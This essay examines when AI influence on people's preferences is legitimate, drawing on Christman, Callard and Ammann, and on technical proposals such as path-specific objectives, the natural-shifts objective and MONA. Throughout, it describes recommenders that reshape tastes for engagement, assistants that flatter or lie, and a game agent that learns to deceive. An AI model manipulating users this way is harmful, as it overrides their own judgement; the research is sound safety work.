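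Christman later changed the question in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, where a preference fails if the person would feel deeply alienated from it on learning how it formed. Alienation here means experiencing the preference as a constraint, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. People don't have to be enthusiastic about everything they want, so a preference they accept with mixed feelings still passes.

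Christman's example is a woman devoted to revolutionary activities. She discovers that she is still so devoted only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disavow the revolutionary cause, her autonomy is in question. But a man may think that his parents brought him up too strictly and still accept the character this gave him, and Christman thinks his acceptance is enough for him to be autonomous.

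A developer could try something similar with Alice by showing her that the assistant had learned to soothe her because soothing raised her ratings, and pointing out the conversations in which it did so. She might be appalled and want her old concern for her health back, or she might decide that she used to worry too much and likes her life better now. Either answer would be more informative than another satisfaction score.

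A person taking Christman's test answers with the mind that the assistant helped to form. Weimer makes this objection using the psychological twins. If someone told Beth about the dean's scheme, she might be grateful, since she now values philosophy above almost everything. A converted Bob might be glad that the AI had changed him. The test can therefore miss a conversion that replaced all of a person's old values, though it is good at catching one that left some of them in place.

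Feeling alienated isn't a perfect guide either. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who is married but in love with his cousin. When Jude reflects on his feelings, his Christian upbringing leads him to mistake them for friendly concern. Critics of Christman's approach could fairly say that Jude's love is more truly his own than the reflection that leads him to deny it.

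### Reaching for a value one does not yet hold

Aspiration, in Agnes Callard's sense, is something people do themselves, unlike brainwashing and torture, which happen to them. She asks what reason anyone could have to acquire a new value. A student who already valued classical music for its own sake wouldn't need to learn to value it, and one who saw nothing in it would have no reason to try.

Callard answers that the student can act on a "proleptic reason", which rests on a dim and indirect grasp of something good. The student might notice how much the music moves a friend and suspect that she is missing something. She knows that her grasp is poor, so she doesn't treat her present taste as decisive and keeps listening to pieces that bore her.

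This is an attractive way to divide authority between her earlier and later selves. The beginner decides to start and does the work, while the experienced listener understands what the beginner was seeking. The beginner doesn't need to know in advance what loving the music will be like, which Paul argues she couldn't know.

However, aspiration doesn't give a purely historical test, because somebody can have a dim grasp of a good only if there is something good to grasp. Bob might click on his first conspiracy video with a vague feeling that it could teach him something important, and then work hard to understand the theory. To explain why this isn't aspiration, we would probably have to say that the theory is false or that believing it is bad for him, and we would then be judging the result as well as the process.

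### Three people who come to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, and in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures, and uses it to describe how a change came about, not whether the new values are good.

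To keep the result constant, she imagines three people who all end up loving jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert to which a friend has taken him, but he suspects that jazz has something valuable in it that he can't yet hear. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention, and eventually he loves the music as his friend does.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. It uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make all its members love the music.
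- Finley has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them many videos about its joys. Within a few weeks they are obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it.

Ammann asks how much each person determined the process and how far they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel started the process and could have quit at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then took away most of her control. Finley had no inkling to follow, and a system that a company built largely to make money may have encouraged compulsive watching. Still, nobody coerced them, and Ammann counts Finley's change as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

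The power to change course is useful to designers because they can partly build it. A platform could tell Finley why the jazz videos keep appearing and provide a button that stops them. But the button matters less once the videos have changed what Finley wants, because by then Finley won't want to press it. Designers would therefore need to offer the choice early and repeat it while a person's preferences are still changing.

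Taken strictly, the same requirement would also rule out some changes that seem fine. A woman who chooses to have a child can't halt the process once she loves the child. Mele's condition for the addiction specialist gives a better result, because the mother can't shed her love but doesn't judge that it would be best to shed it. *The Politics of Persons*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Christman, reports that he doesn't require people to be able to revise their deepest commitments either. But Beth can't shed her devotion and doesn't want to, so she would satisfy Mele's condition too. The mother's case differs because she chose to become a parent, whereas the dean changed Beth without asking her.

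Ammann presents her test as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education. Those will be difficult cases because parents pass on values to children who are too young to direct the process or stop it.

### Preferences about how one's preferences change

People also have views about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Diana might be happy for her trainer to remind her how good she felt after her last workout, but not for it to shame her about her weight, even if both would get her exercising. Franklin and colleagues call such views preference-change preferences. These differ from meta-preferences, such as Diana's wish to enjoy exercise.

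Franklin and colleagues suggest that people have strong reason to want influences that don't manipulate them, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. They find a similar concern in the European Union's draft AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause them harm. The adopted law also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but it still requires actual or likely harm. Someone might object to subliminal messages even if they did him good. His preference-change preferences would include that objection, but the law would not cover it.

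A fixed list of forbidden methods could also be too strict. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to take away his craving. He gives up control over part of the process, but for a reason of his own.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, these preferences could work as a limit on what the AI may do. The designers would draw up a set P of permitted actions and look for the policy π that maximises

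E_π[ Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1, with every a_t in P.

The limit can separate Bob's case from Diana's if P excludes the conspiracy videos and includes the kind of reminder Diana has agreed to. Bob's AI can then only leave him alone, while Diana's trainer may use such reminders.

But somebody still has to decide whose reward function R the formula should use. For Bob, the designers can discard the conspiracy theorist's scores as the product of a bad process. Diana's case is harder because nobody manipulated her into being tired, and she agreed to the reminders that energise her. Both of her preferences formed in acceptable ways, but they still conflict. The same is true of the woman who lived for her career at twenty-five and loves being a mother at thirty-two. If both preferences are acceptable in this sense, looking at how they formed can't tell us which one her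 assistant should follow.

### The regress

Suppose Finley learns how the recommender works and approves of it because they think a good feed should keep leading people to new enthusiasms. They may have picked up that standard from years of using the feed. To know whether we can trust the standard, we would have to examine how it arose, which requires a further standard. That one has a history too, so the checking never seems to end.

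This objection first arose against Frankfurt. If a desire is mine because I approve of it, then my approval also needs to be mine, and approving of the approval only moves the question up a level. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment ends the series of approvals, and later that it is enough for a person to be satisfied with her motives, without restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction does end the series, but a thoroughly brainwashed person may feel no restlessness either.

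Christman replies that a person's reflection has to be free only of factors that prevent normal self-awareness. His examples include intimidation, drugs that destroy concentration, and schooling that leaves people barely able to question anything. We can check for these without tracing the history of every standard the person uses. The reply works for Elsa while the cult is drugging her, but less well for Beth, who can concentrate and ask questions as well as anyone.

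Christman also excludes distortions that guarantee a particular verdict, and Beth's implanted values arguably do this. But ordinary values can do it too. A woman whose parents taught her to hate cruelty will almost certainly approve of having learned to hate it. To explain why Beth's approval is worth less than hers, we have to return to how each of them got her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) warns of circularity here, because it is very difficult to distinguish reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the idea of autonomy we set out to explain.

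A more convincing reply drops the requirement that a preference have a good history and requires only that it lack a bad one. Mele defends a negative requirement of this kind for moral responsibility. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values, and who can drop any value she likes. She has never done anything, so she can't have acquired her values through earlier choices. But nobody has overridden her judgement either, and if such a being is possible, Mele sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own.

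This also makes sense of childhood. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, a 2021 paper by the philosopher Michael McKenna, proposes that an account of responsibility should set a historical requirement for developed agents but not for those just developing, such as toddlers. A similar rule for preferences would accept the first values a child picks up, except perhaps those produced by abuse or indoctrination. It would test later influences by whether they worked through the judgement the child had by then or bypassed it. Checking back through a person's history would therefore end in early childhood, and nobody would need to have formed their own first standards.

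For an adult who starts using an AI assistant at forty, the natural standards are her existing views about lying, flattery and pressure, which the assistant did nothing to form. Its developers could hold it to those. Her earlier self would then have authority over the assistant's methods, while her later self could still reach conclusions the earlier one would have disliked. The young landowner who despised the peasants would have refused to become their friend, but he might have agreed that an honest argument is a fair way to change someone's mind. The arrangement is much weaker for someone who has talked to an assistant since the age of five, because she has no adult standards from before it.

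### Good changes by bad routes

*Manipulated Agents*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Mele, describes Chuck, a bad man whom manipulators make good just before he performs a good deed. Mele thinks Chuck isn't morally responsible for the deed. That may be right about how much praise he deserves, but it doesn't tell us how to treat him afterwards. Suppose Chuck now wants to volunteer at a hospital and asks an AI assistant to find him a place. If an inauthentic preference had no authority at all, the assistant would have no reason to help him, and might even have a reason to serve his former cruel aims.

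The manipulators had no right to rewrite Chuck's character, but that doesn't mean somebody should now rewrite it again. That would be a second manipulation with a worse result. The hospital's patients also give the assistant a reason to help, whatever the source of Chuck's kindness.

Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some good changes because of how they were brought about. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process secured legitimacy for each person it affected. She thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. People who care most about ending wars may find this hard to accept, but a rule that allowed the button would have to let anyone press it who was sure enough of their own idea of peace, including people who were wrong.

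The size of the change also matters. In another of Mele's stories, Phil is a kind man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to conclude that Phil isn't responsible for this good deed. The surgeons wronged him, but almost everything that led him to help was already his.

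A preference that was formed badly can also become a person's own later. Imagine an assistant that gets a man to give up smoking by inventing an alarming scan result. When he finds out, he is furious about the lie but doesn't want to start again. Although the assistant was wrong to lie to him, his preference not to smoke is now his own on Christman's test, much like the character of the man with the strict parents.

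Time can have a similar effect if it gives the person a real chance to change her mind. Suppose Elsa leaves the cult and spends the next ten years among people who don't care what music she likes. She tries other kinds, could easily drop jazz, and still loves it. It would be odd to insist that her love of jazz is still the cult's and not her own. Someone who still talks every day to the assistant that changed her preference has had no such time away, so her continuing approval is weaker evidence that the preference has become her own.

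## The case for the self the AI never influenced

Elsa spent ten years away from the cult, so we have a fair idea of what she wants without it. When a user has had no such break from her AI assistant, the developers could still try to work out what she would have wanted if the assistant had not influenced her, and score its help by those preferences.

Supporters of the uninfluenced self think it spares developers a judgement they are badly placed to make. Under an outside standard, somebody has to write down what is good for Walter, and if authority depends on how preferences form, somebody has to decide which methods of forming them are acceptable. But if an AI gains nothing by changing what people want, its developers may not have to do either. They needn't know whether Finley is better off loving jazz, as long as the recommender gains nothing by making Finley love it.

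Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a general training method. They prefer an AI with no incentive to shape its users' preferences to one with an incentive to instill the "right" ones. They still allow preferences to change. Finley may come to love jazz, and the recommender may even contribute to it by accident, but it should not recommend jazz in order to change Finley.

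### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into parts that designers can safely reward an AI for influencing and parts that they can't. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to score and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs, for example, may have no defensible ranking, and even if they did, we might not trust a company's engineers to write it down. An AI that set out to change people's beliefs could also do a lot of harm.

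Removing the AI's incentive makes the AI safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at that part are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many different directions. That is plausible for someone who reads several newspapers and argues with friends, but less so for Walter, who hears from almost no one but his companion. They say that stability seems hard to prove, although a single ordinary behaviour with bad results would disprove it.

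### Scoring an action as if it had changed nobody

An AI has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The jazz videos change Finley's tastes, and those tastes lead to the clicks the AI is rewarded for. Leaving tastes out of the reward function doesn't break this chain, because the clicks still depend on Finley's tastes.

A path-specific objective breaks the chain when it calculates the score. It credits the AI only for effects that don't run through the delicate part, in three steps:

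1. Choose a default action, such as recommending videos at random.
2. Work out how the person's preferences would develop after the default action.
3. Score the action that the AI is considering by its other effects, on the assumption that the person's preferences develop as in step 2.

Let a be the action under consideration, ā the default action, and Z the person's preferences over time. An ordinary AI chooses the action that maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_a), where U is its total reward and Z_a is how preferences develop after a. The path-specific objective replaces this with

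U(a, Z_ā).

Strictly, the path-specific effect of the action is U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā), but the second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. Both calculations need an assumption about what the AI will do later, and Farquhar and colleagues use the policy it currently expects to follow.

Suppose that Finley would click on 10 of the next 100 jazz videos if their tastes developed by default, but on 60 if the videos had first made Finley obsessed with jazz. Finley would click on 30 of 100 comedy clips in either case. An ordinary recommender shows jazz, because 60 is more than 30. Under the path-specific objective, jazz scores only 10, so the recommender shows comedy. If a friend then took Finley to some good concerts and the default figure for jazz rose to 50, the recommender would switch to jazz. The objective lets the recommender respond to changes in taste that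 come from other sources, but doesn't reward it for causing them.

The calculation starts again at each decision from the preferences the person has by then. The uninfluenced self in this method is therefore Finley as they would develop from that point on under the default, not as they would be if they had never used the platform. Any change the recommender has already caused by accident becomes part of the next starting point.

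Step 2 is the hardest in practice. No experiment can fully measure the effect over several steps, because it would need a Finley who watches the jazz videos and still develops the tastes of a Finley who doesn't. Designers have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to estimate how the preferences would develop:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate a trustworthy default policy and see how the preferences change under it. They consider this the most principled choice.
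- **State baseline:** use a rule for how such preferences usually change, without simulating what the AI does.
- **Fixed state:** assume that the preferences stay as they are now.

The fixed state resembles the frozen preference model behind the initial-reward objective, and it similarly risks locking in a person's preferences. It is therefore reasonable only if those preferences would change little anyway.

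### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round takes too long and earns only 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. An ordinary agent does this, then takes the short way and earns 10.

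The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it scores each plan as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. The short way scores 0 even if the agent barges the person aside, so it takes the long way and gets 1. This is less than it could get by barging, because the reward function leaves out the person, whom the designers also care about.

An 11-point penalty for barging would have solved this case by bringing the ordinary agent's total to −1. But that works only because everyone can see what is wrong with pushing people into rivers. Nobody knows how to write a similar penalty for giving someone the wrong taste in music or the wrong politics, and the method is meant for cases like those.

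If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately used the path it had cleared. They think designers often want this flexibility. The same flexibility is more troubling with preferences, because a recommender that had hooked Finley by accident could keep feeding the obsession. Its objective would give it no reason to undo the change, just as the agent's objective gives it no reason to pull the person out of the river.

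### What happened to simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The system earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and appeared more often, and users grew more interested in whatever type of article the system showed them. Training periodically replaced the least successful systems with copies of the most successful ones, which favoured systems whose users had become predictable. The path-specific versions made this selection using scores based on the preferences users would have had by default. For the policy baseline, the default was to recommend articles at random.

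Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, and training time rose by less than 15 percent. But the drift did not stop, and even a system that recommended articles entirely at random caused some.

The simulated users were unstable in this sense, because they came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics again and again, so it can narrow their tastes even with no incentive to do so. Real readers may be more stable, since the designers assumed that exposure creates interest. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. An AI could then radicalise the user while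 trying only to interest them.

The experiment also shows how much depends on what designers treat as delicate. Its designers put users' interests in that category but left the system free to build loyalty, on the assumption that a platform may earn loyalty through good service. The path-specific versions therefore had little effect on how loyalty changed. That seems fair for a news site. But if Walter's companion treated his attachment to it as loyalty, the same training would leave it free to cultivate the preference that worries his daughter. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and their method still leaves it to designers, though it spares them other moral judgements.

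### Estimating how people would have changed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate the uninfluenced self from data that platforms already have. They trained a model on records of what a recommender had offered users and what the users chose. The model learned to predict how preferences would change under a different recommender before anyone deployed it.

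They wanted to compare those changes with "natural" ones, ideally the changes in a user who had access to all the content, could take it all in and had full control over how their preferences developed. No such user exists, so they used the changes they predicted under a random recommender. They then trained a new recommender to score well by three equally weighted sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones and the ones they would have developed naturally.

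In their simulation, some preferences made users more predictable, which gave a recommender that planned ahead a reason to push people towards them. These are the average total scores over 1,000 simulated users:

| Preferences doing the scoring | Trained for engagement alone | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
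| Those the user would have developed naturally | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained only for engagement scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to produce. Judged by the preferences of uninfluenced users, the choices it led people to make had negative value. The other recommender got about 30 percent less engagement but scored far higher on both of the other measures. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because it was trained on those measures. The more informative result is that it improved this much while keeping most of the engagement.

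The researchers got these figures by training and scoring the recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked, which no platform has about real people. When they trained both recommenders with their learned model instead, the ranking stayed the same. But the model overestimated the combined score of the recommender trained for engagement alone, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A platform that relied on such a model could identify the worse of two systems and still underestimate how bad it was. The researchers also had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and they caution that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

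Newer simulators have some of the same limits. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tested a learned model of users by altering their histories, and the model's predicted engagement changed to match. Estimating what people would have done under a default policy requires that ability. But the study used the model to train a recommender for engagement, and the scores over ten simulated rounds came from the simulator itself. The study calls the simulator a useful proxy and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". A prediction of whether a user would have clicked is also easier to check than a prediction of what they would have valued.

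### The natural-shifts objective

In their later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues express the uninfluenced self's authority as the natural-shifts objective. The AI should choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t under that policy. The formula weights each possible state's score for the step by the probability of that state. It assumes the AI has had no influence from the beginning, whereas the path-specific method starts again at each decision.

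If Bob starts with his original preferences, he would keep them without the AI, so every conspiracy video scores −100 and the AI never shows one. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, he would return to his original preferences after one step without the AI. The AI is therefore judged by his altered preferences at the first step and by his original ones after that. Over three steps, showing one video and then stopping scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Stopping at once scores −80, and showing a video every time scores −100. The AI therefore shows Bob one video and then lets him recover, while an AI that served the preferences he had at the start would have kept him a conspiracy theorist permanently.

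Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and without her trainer she would stay tired on the couch, so under this objective the trainer should leave her there. As Carroll and colleagues point out, this means forgoing the chance to help people develop better preferences than they would have developed anyway. Someone who favours the uninfluenced self can accept this drawback to avoid letting developers decide which preferences are better, but it is a serious drawback for a personal trainer.

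The objective also fails to prevent some harmful influence, because it ignores the preferences people have after the AI has changed them, whether it changed them for better or worse. Derek would stay ambitious if his assistant left him alone, so the objective scores outcomes only by his ambitious preferences. Those favour poetry, so the assistant pushes him into the life he will hate. Clickbait causes a similar problem. A user who had never seen any would still trust the feed and find misleading headlines attractive. The recommender can therefore score well by showing clickbait at every step, however far ahead it plans, because the real user's disillusionment doesn't affect the score.

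### Forbidding all influence

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, the constrained real-time objective. It lets each self score its own moments but allows the AI to use only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been. The AI should maximise

E_π[ Σ R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1, subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

where ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states that the person goes through. The constraint requires every possible sequence to be as likely with the AI as without it.

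This rule protects Derek, since pushing him into poetry would change what he wants. It also keeps Bob from watching a last video that would delay his recovery. But it would leave Taylor stuck between cooking and teaching, because either career would change Taylor's preferences. The natural-shifts objective would let the AI help, since it scores outcomes by the preferences of the stuck Taylor, who would welcome either career.

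The two rules also differ on ordinary recommendations. Suppose a woman would enjoy a documentary about birds and might take up birdwatching afterwards. An AI that follows the natural-shifts objective can recommend the film because she would enjoy it as she is, and the new hobby is a side effect. The constrained objective forbids the recommendation if it changes her chances of becoming a birdwatcher at all. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this rule.

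A more practical rule would allow limited influence. *Constructive Alignment* caps preference change by limiting the distance between the average preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a reference policy. For an educational AI, the reference policy could be a human tutor rather than inaction, which would let the AI change a student about as much as a tutor would.

Comparing averages can miss an AI's influence, however. Imagine an AI that is equally likely to turn a political moderate into a passionate left-winger or an equally passionate right-winger. The average outcome is still a moderate, so this measure would show no influence. The constrained objective would detect the influence because it compares the whole range of ways the person might develop.

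### When influence is the only way to score

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, used path-specific objectives to stop an agent from deceiving another player. In their first game, the agent is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and the other player wants to attack only a weak opponent. The agent gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. An ordinary agent always defends, so that it looks strong. When the researchers removed the agent's influence on the other player's decision during training, it learned to retreat when weak, which is the honest policy.

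In the second game, the agent sees a number that the other player has to guess, and it scores only by influencing the guess. With that influence removed, every policy scores the same and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method prevents an agent from learning to deceive people, but also from learning to teach, persuade or coordinate with them. They got better results from a "shield", which checks each new policy and rejects it only if it deceives. Both games are tiny. The shield also needs a definition of deception, so its designers have to make the kind of judgement about acceptable influence that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

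The designers of an AI tutor could avoid part of the problem by treating only a student's values as delicate and rewarding the tutor for what she learns. The tutor would then have a reason to teach her music theory but no reason to make her love music. But the designers would have to separate her knowledge from her values, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any learning method can do that cleanly. This approach also wouldn't help Diana, who needs her trainer to change what she feels like doing.

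Another way to remove the incentive is to stop the AI from planning around its later rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the long run, made without waiting to see the results. In the ice-cream example, barging earns 0 immediately and the long way earns 1, so the agent takes the long way unless the overseer approves of barging.

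Nobody has to work out how the person would have developed without the AI. But which changes are worth making now depends on the overseer's forecast. If the overseer is also the user, the agent can still earn approval by flattering them in a single answer.

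## Whether the uninfluenced self is an arbitrary standard

Suppose developers knew exactly what each user would have wanted if her assistant had never influenced her. They would still need a reason to score the assistant by those preferences instead of the ones she actually has.

One reason would be that the uninfluenced self is her true self, and that anything the assistant has added is a distortion. A more modest reason is that an assistant scored in this way has nothing to gain by changing her. Some courts assign cases to judges by lot so that neither side can pick a judge who suits it, not because the lot finds the wisest judge. On the modest view, the uninfluenced self is a similar safeguard, because the assistant did not shape the preferences it has to satisfy.

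There are at least five arguments that the uninfluenced self is an arbitrary standard. Most of them weaken the idea of a true self more than the idea of a safeguard.

### Uninfluenced by what?

The phrase "without the AI" can describe quite different lives. Take an invented example. Ines could spend an hour each evening talking to her AI assistant. The hour costs her 4 points, because she would otherwise spend it on something else, and what she gets from it depends on what she has grown used to:

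| | Value of the hour | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ines if she had no assistant | 2 | −2 |
| Ines if she had a rival company's assistant | 6 | 2 |
| Ines as she is | 9 | 5 |

Whether the assistant should suggest the conversation depends on which Ines it should serve. Over a year of evenings, the suggestion scores −730 by the standard of the Ines who never had an assistant, and 730 by that of the Ines who signed up with a rival. She might also have relied on a human adviser, such as her sister, and come to value the hour differently again. The rival's assistant may be the most realistic comparison, since she would probably have bought it instead, but then the developers are measuring their influence against another company's.

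Researchers who study social media have a similar problem, because anyone who claims that an algorithm amplifies certain posts needs a neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues list baselines that researchers have used, including a feed in reverse chronological order, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. Even random recommendations can change people's preferences. In the earlier simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' preferences drifted one way under random recommendations and the opposite way under recommenders trained for engagement.

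Taking away every algorithm might not settle what a person wants either. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) draws on evidence that people often make up their preferences when they have to choose. A long-standing vegetarian at a Chinese restaurant is unlikely to order a steak, but her ranking of the unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might change with her company or the menu's font. Hausman thinks economists who try to recover people's "purified" preferences are often inventing a ranking that never existed. If Ines has no settled view about talking to an AI, there may be no single figure for what the hour would be worth to her without one.

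The best reply is that the safeguard works with any of these defaults. Suppose that a year of flattery would raise the value Ines places on the hour from 9 to 20. The assistant's score for each hour would rise from 5 to 16 if it were based on her actual preferences, but would stay at −2 or 2 if it were based on either default. Farquhar and colleagues show that path-specific objectives remove the incentive to control a person's preferences whichever default the designers choose, provided that the AI's action can't affect the designers' estimate of how those preferences would develop.

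But the default still decides whether the assistant encourages Ines to spend her evenings talking to it, so a company might choose the default that is best for business, such as the most addictive rival it can find. If that product would have led Ines to value the hour at 12, the score rises to 8 without anyone having to change her. The company would then have an incentive to rig the comparison, even though the assistant would have none to manipulate Ines. The trustworthy default that Farquhar and colleagues recommend should rule out an addictive product. But whoever checks the choice needs some idea of how an assistant ought to treat people, so developers who use this standard can't avoid that judgement altogether.

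### The influences that came first

Parents, teachers and many advertisements shaped even the uninfluenced Ines. If advertisements made her want expensive skin cream, an assistant that serves her uninfluenced self will help her find it. Poverty and subordination can affect people more deeply. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. A woman whose village taught her to expect nothing but housekeeping might well keep that expectation if no AI ever spoke to her. It would be perverse to call this her true self just because no AI had shaped it.

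The safeguard works whether or not the earlier influences were good. An assistant can't go back and create the advertisements Ines saw at twelve, and under this standard it gains nothing by adding to their effect. Developers who think the village taught the woman too little can add an outside standard, such as a requirement to keep a nursing course available to her. The assistant would still have no motive to make her want the course or put her off it.

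This reply works only if the default leaves out everything the developer has done to the user. Suppose a company shows Ines advertisements for AI companionship for two years and then sells her an assistant. If the comparison starts on the day she buys it, the company gets credit for serving a wish it created. The comparison should start before the company first reached her, even if it did so through another product.

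### When everybody has an assistant

Most of Ines's friends use AI, and so do her doctor and the journalists she reads. To picture her without any influence from AI, developers would have to imagine a different society, in which she might have another job and other friends. Even if they knew what she would want in that society, it isn't clear why those wishes should guide the actual Ines. *Constructive Alignment* calls preventing AI from influencing people's preferences "an implausible goal" and proposes to govern the influence instead.

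Removing the technology from one person's life gives a closer comparison. *Constructive Alignment* describes a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They became less polarised and reported greater well-being, but they followed the news less. Anyone looking for their true selves would have to decide whether the less polarised person or the better-informed one was real. The participants also still lived among people who used Facebook, so the study couldn't show who they would have been in a world without it.

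A safeguard can use a much closer comparison. The path-specific method considers only how Ines's preferences would develop from today if the assistant did something else next, in the world as it is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same framework covers decoupled approval, an earlier proposal to stop AI systems from tampering with their own rewards. The AI takes one action but is rewarded for a different action drawn from the same policy, so it can't raise an action's score by using that action to corrupt the judge. The default here is the AI's own usual behaviour, which removes the motive to tamper even though that behaviour still influences the person.

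Widespread AI creates one serious problem for the safeguard. If the same assistant talks to Ines and all her friends, it can influence her through them even without influencing her directly. Suppose that her friends' new habits raise from 2 to 5 the value she would place on the hour without an assistant. The assistant has then raised the score from −2 to 1. No single conversation with Ines would raise the score this way, but training that compares whole policies across millions of users could still favour a policy that shifts everybody's values. Developers could avoid this by estimating the default from people the assistant hasn't reached, but as it spreads, there will be fewer of them, and they will have less in common with Ines.

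### Teaching and therapy

The standard also gives an AI no credit for improving what people want, which is why Diana stayed on the couch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Omar is afraid to leave his flat. A walk has a benefit of 1 for him and a burden of 3, so it scores −2. After therapy, the benefit would rise to 10 and the score to 7. If a therapy chatbot has to score walks by the preferences Omar would have had without its influence, they stay at −2 however well the therapy works, and the chatbot has no reason to offer it.

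A more generous default doesn't solve this. Without the chatbot, Omar might have seen a human therapist and come to enjoy walks by the end of treatment. But the chatbot would then be scored by the preferences of that treated Omar, whatever state the real Omar is in. It would get 7 for a walk even if he were still terrified, so it would have a reason to hurry him out of the door and none to treat his fear. *Constructive Alignment* avoids this problem because it uses its human tutor only to limit how far an AI may change a student, not to supply the preferences for scoring.

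A more promising approach starts from the fact that people often want to change. The Omar who never met the chatbot is sick of being afraid, and he might rate losing the fear at 50. If developers let him score changes in his own state of mind, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, the chatbot has an incentive to cure him. It is rewarded only for changing him in a direction he had already chosen, and it can't increase its score by giving him new ideas about which changes are good. He would still need protection from bad methods, since the chatbot might also get him out by telling him stories about the dangers of staying indoors.

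This covers much of teaching and therapy, because students and patients often ask for it. It doesn't cover changes that people did not already want, such as the young landowner's change of heart about the peasants. The safeguard has a real drawback in such cases. Whether we should accept it depends on how far we would trust a developer to decide which unrequested changes are improvements.

### A stranger's preferences

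Tomás was a tax lawyer when he began using his assistant. A chance remark it made led him to volunteer at a hospital, and ten years later he is a nurse. Without the assistant, he would still be a lawyer who finds hospitals depressing. An assistant that served the wishes of that lawyer would fill Tomás's reading list with tax cases and steer him away from hospitals. Tomás has little more reason to defer to the lawyer than to any other stranger, and calling the lawyer his true self would treat ten years of his life as a mistake.

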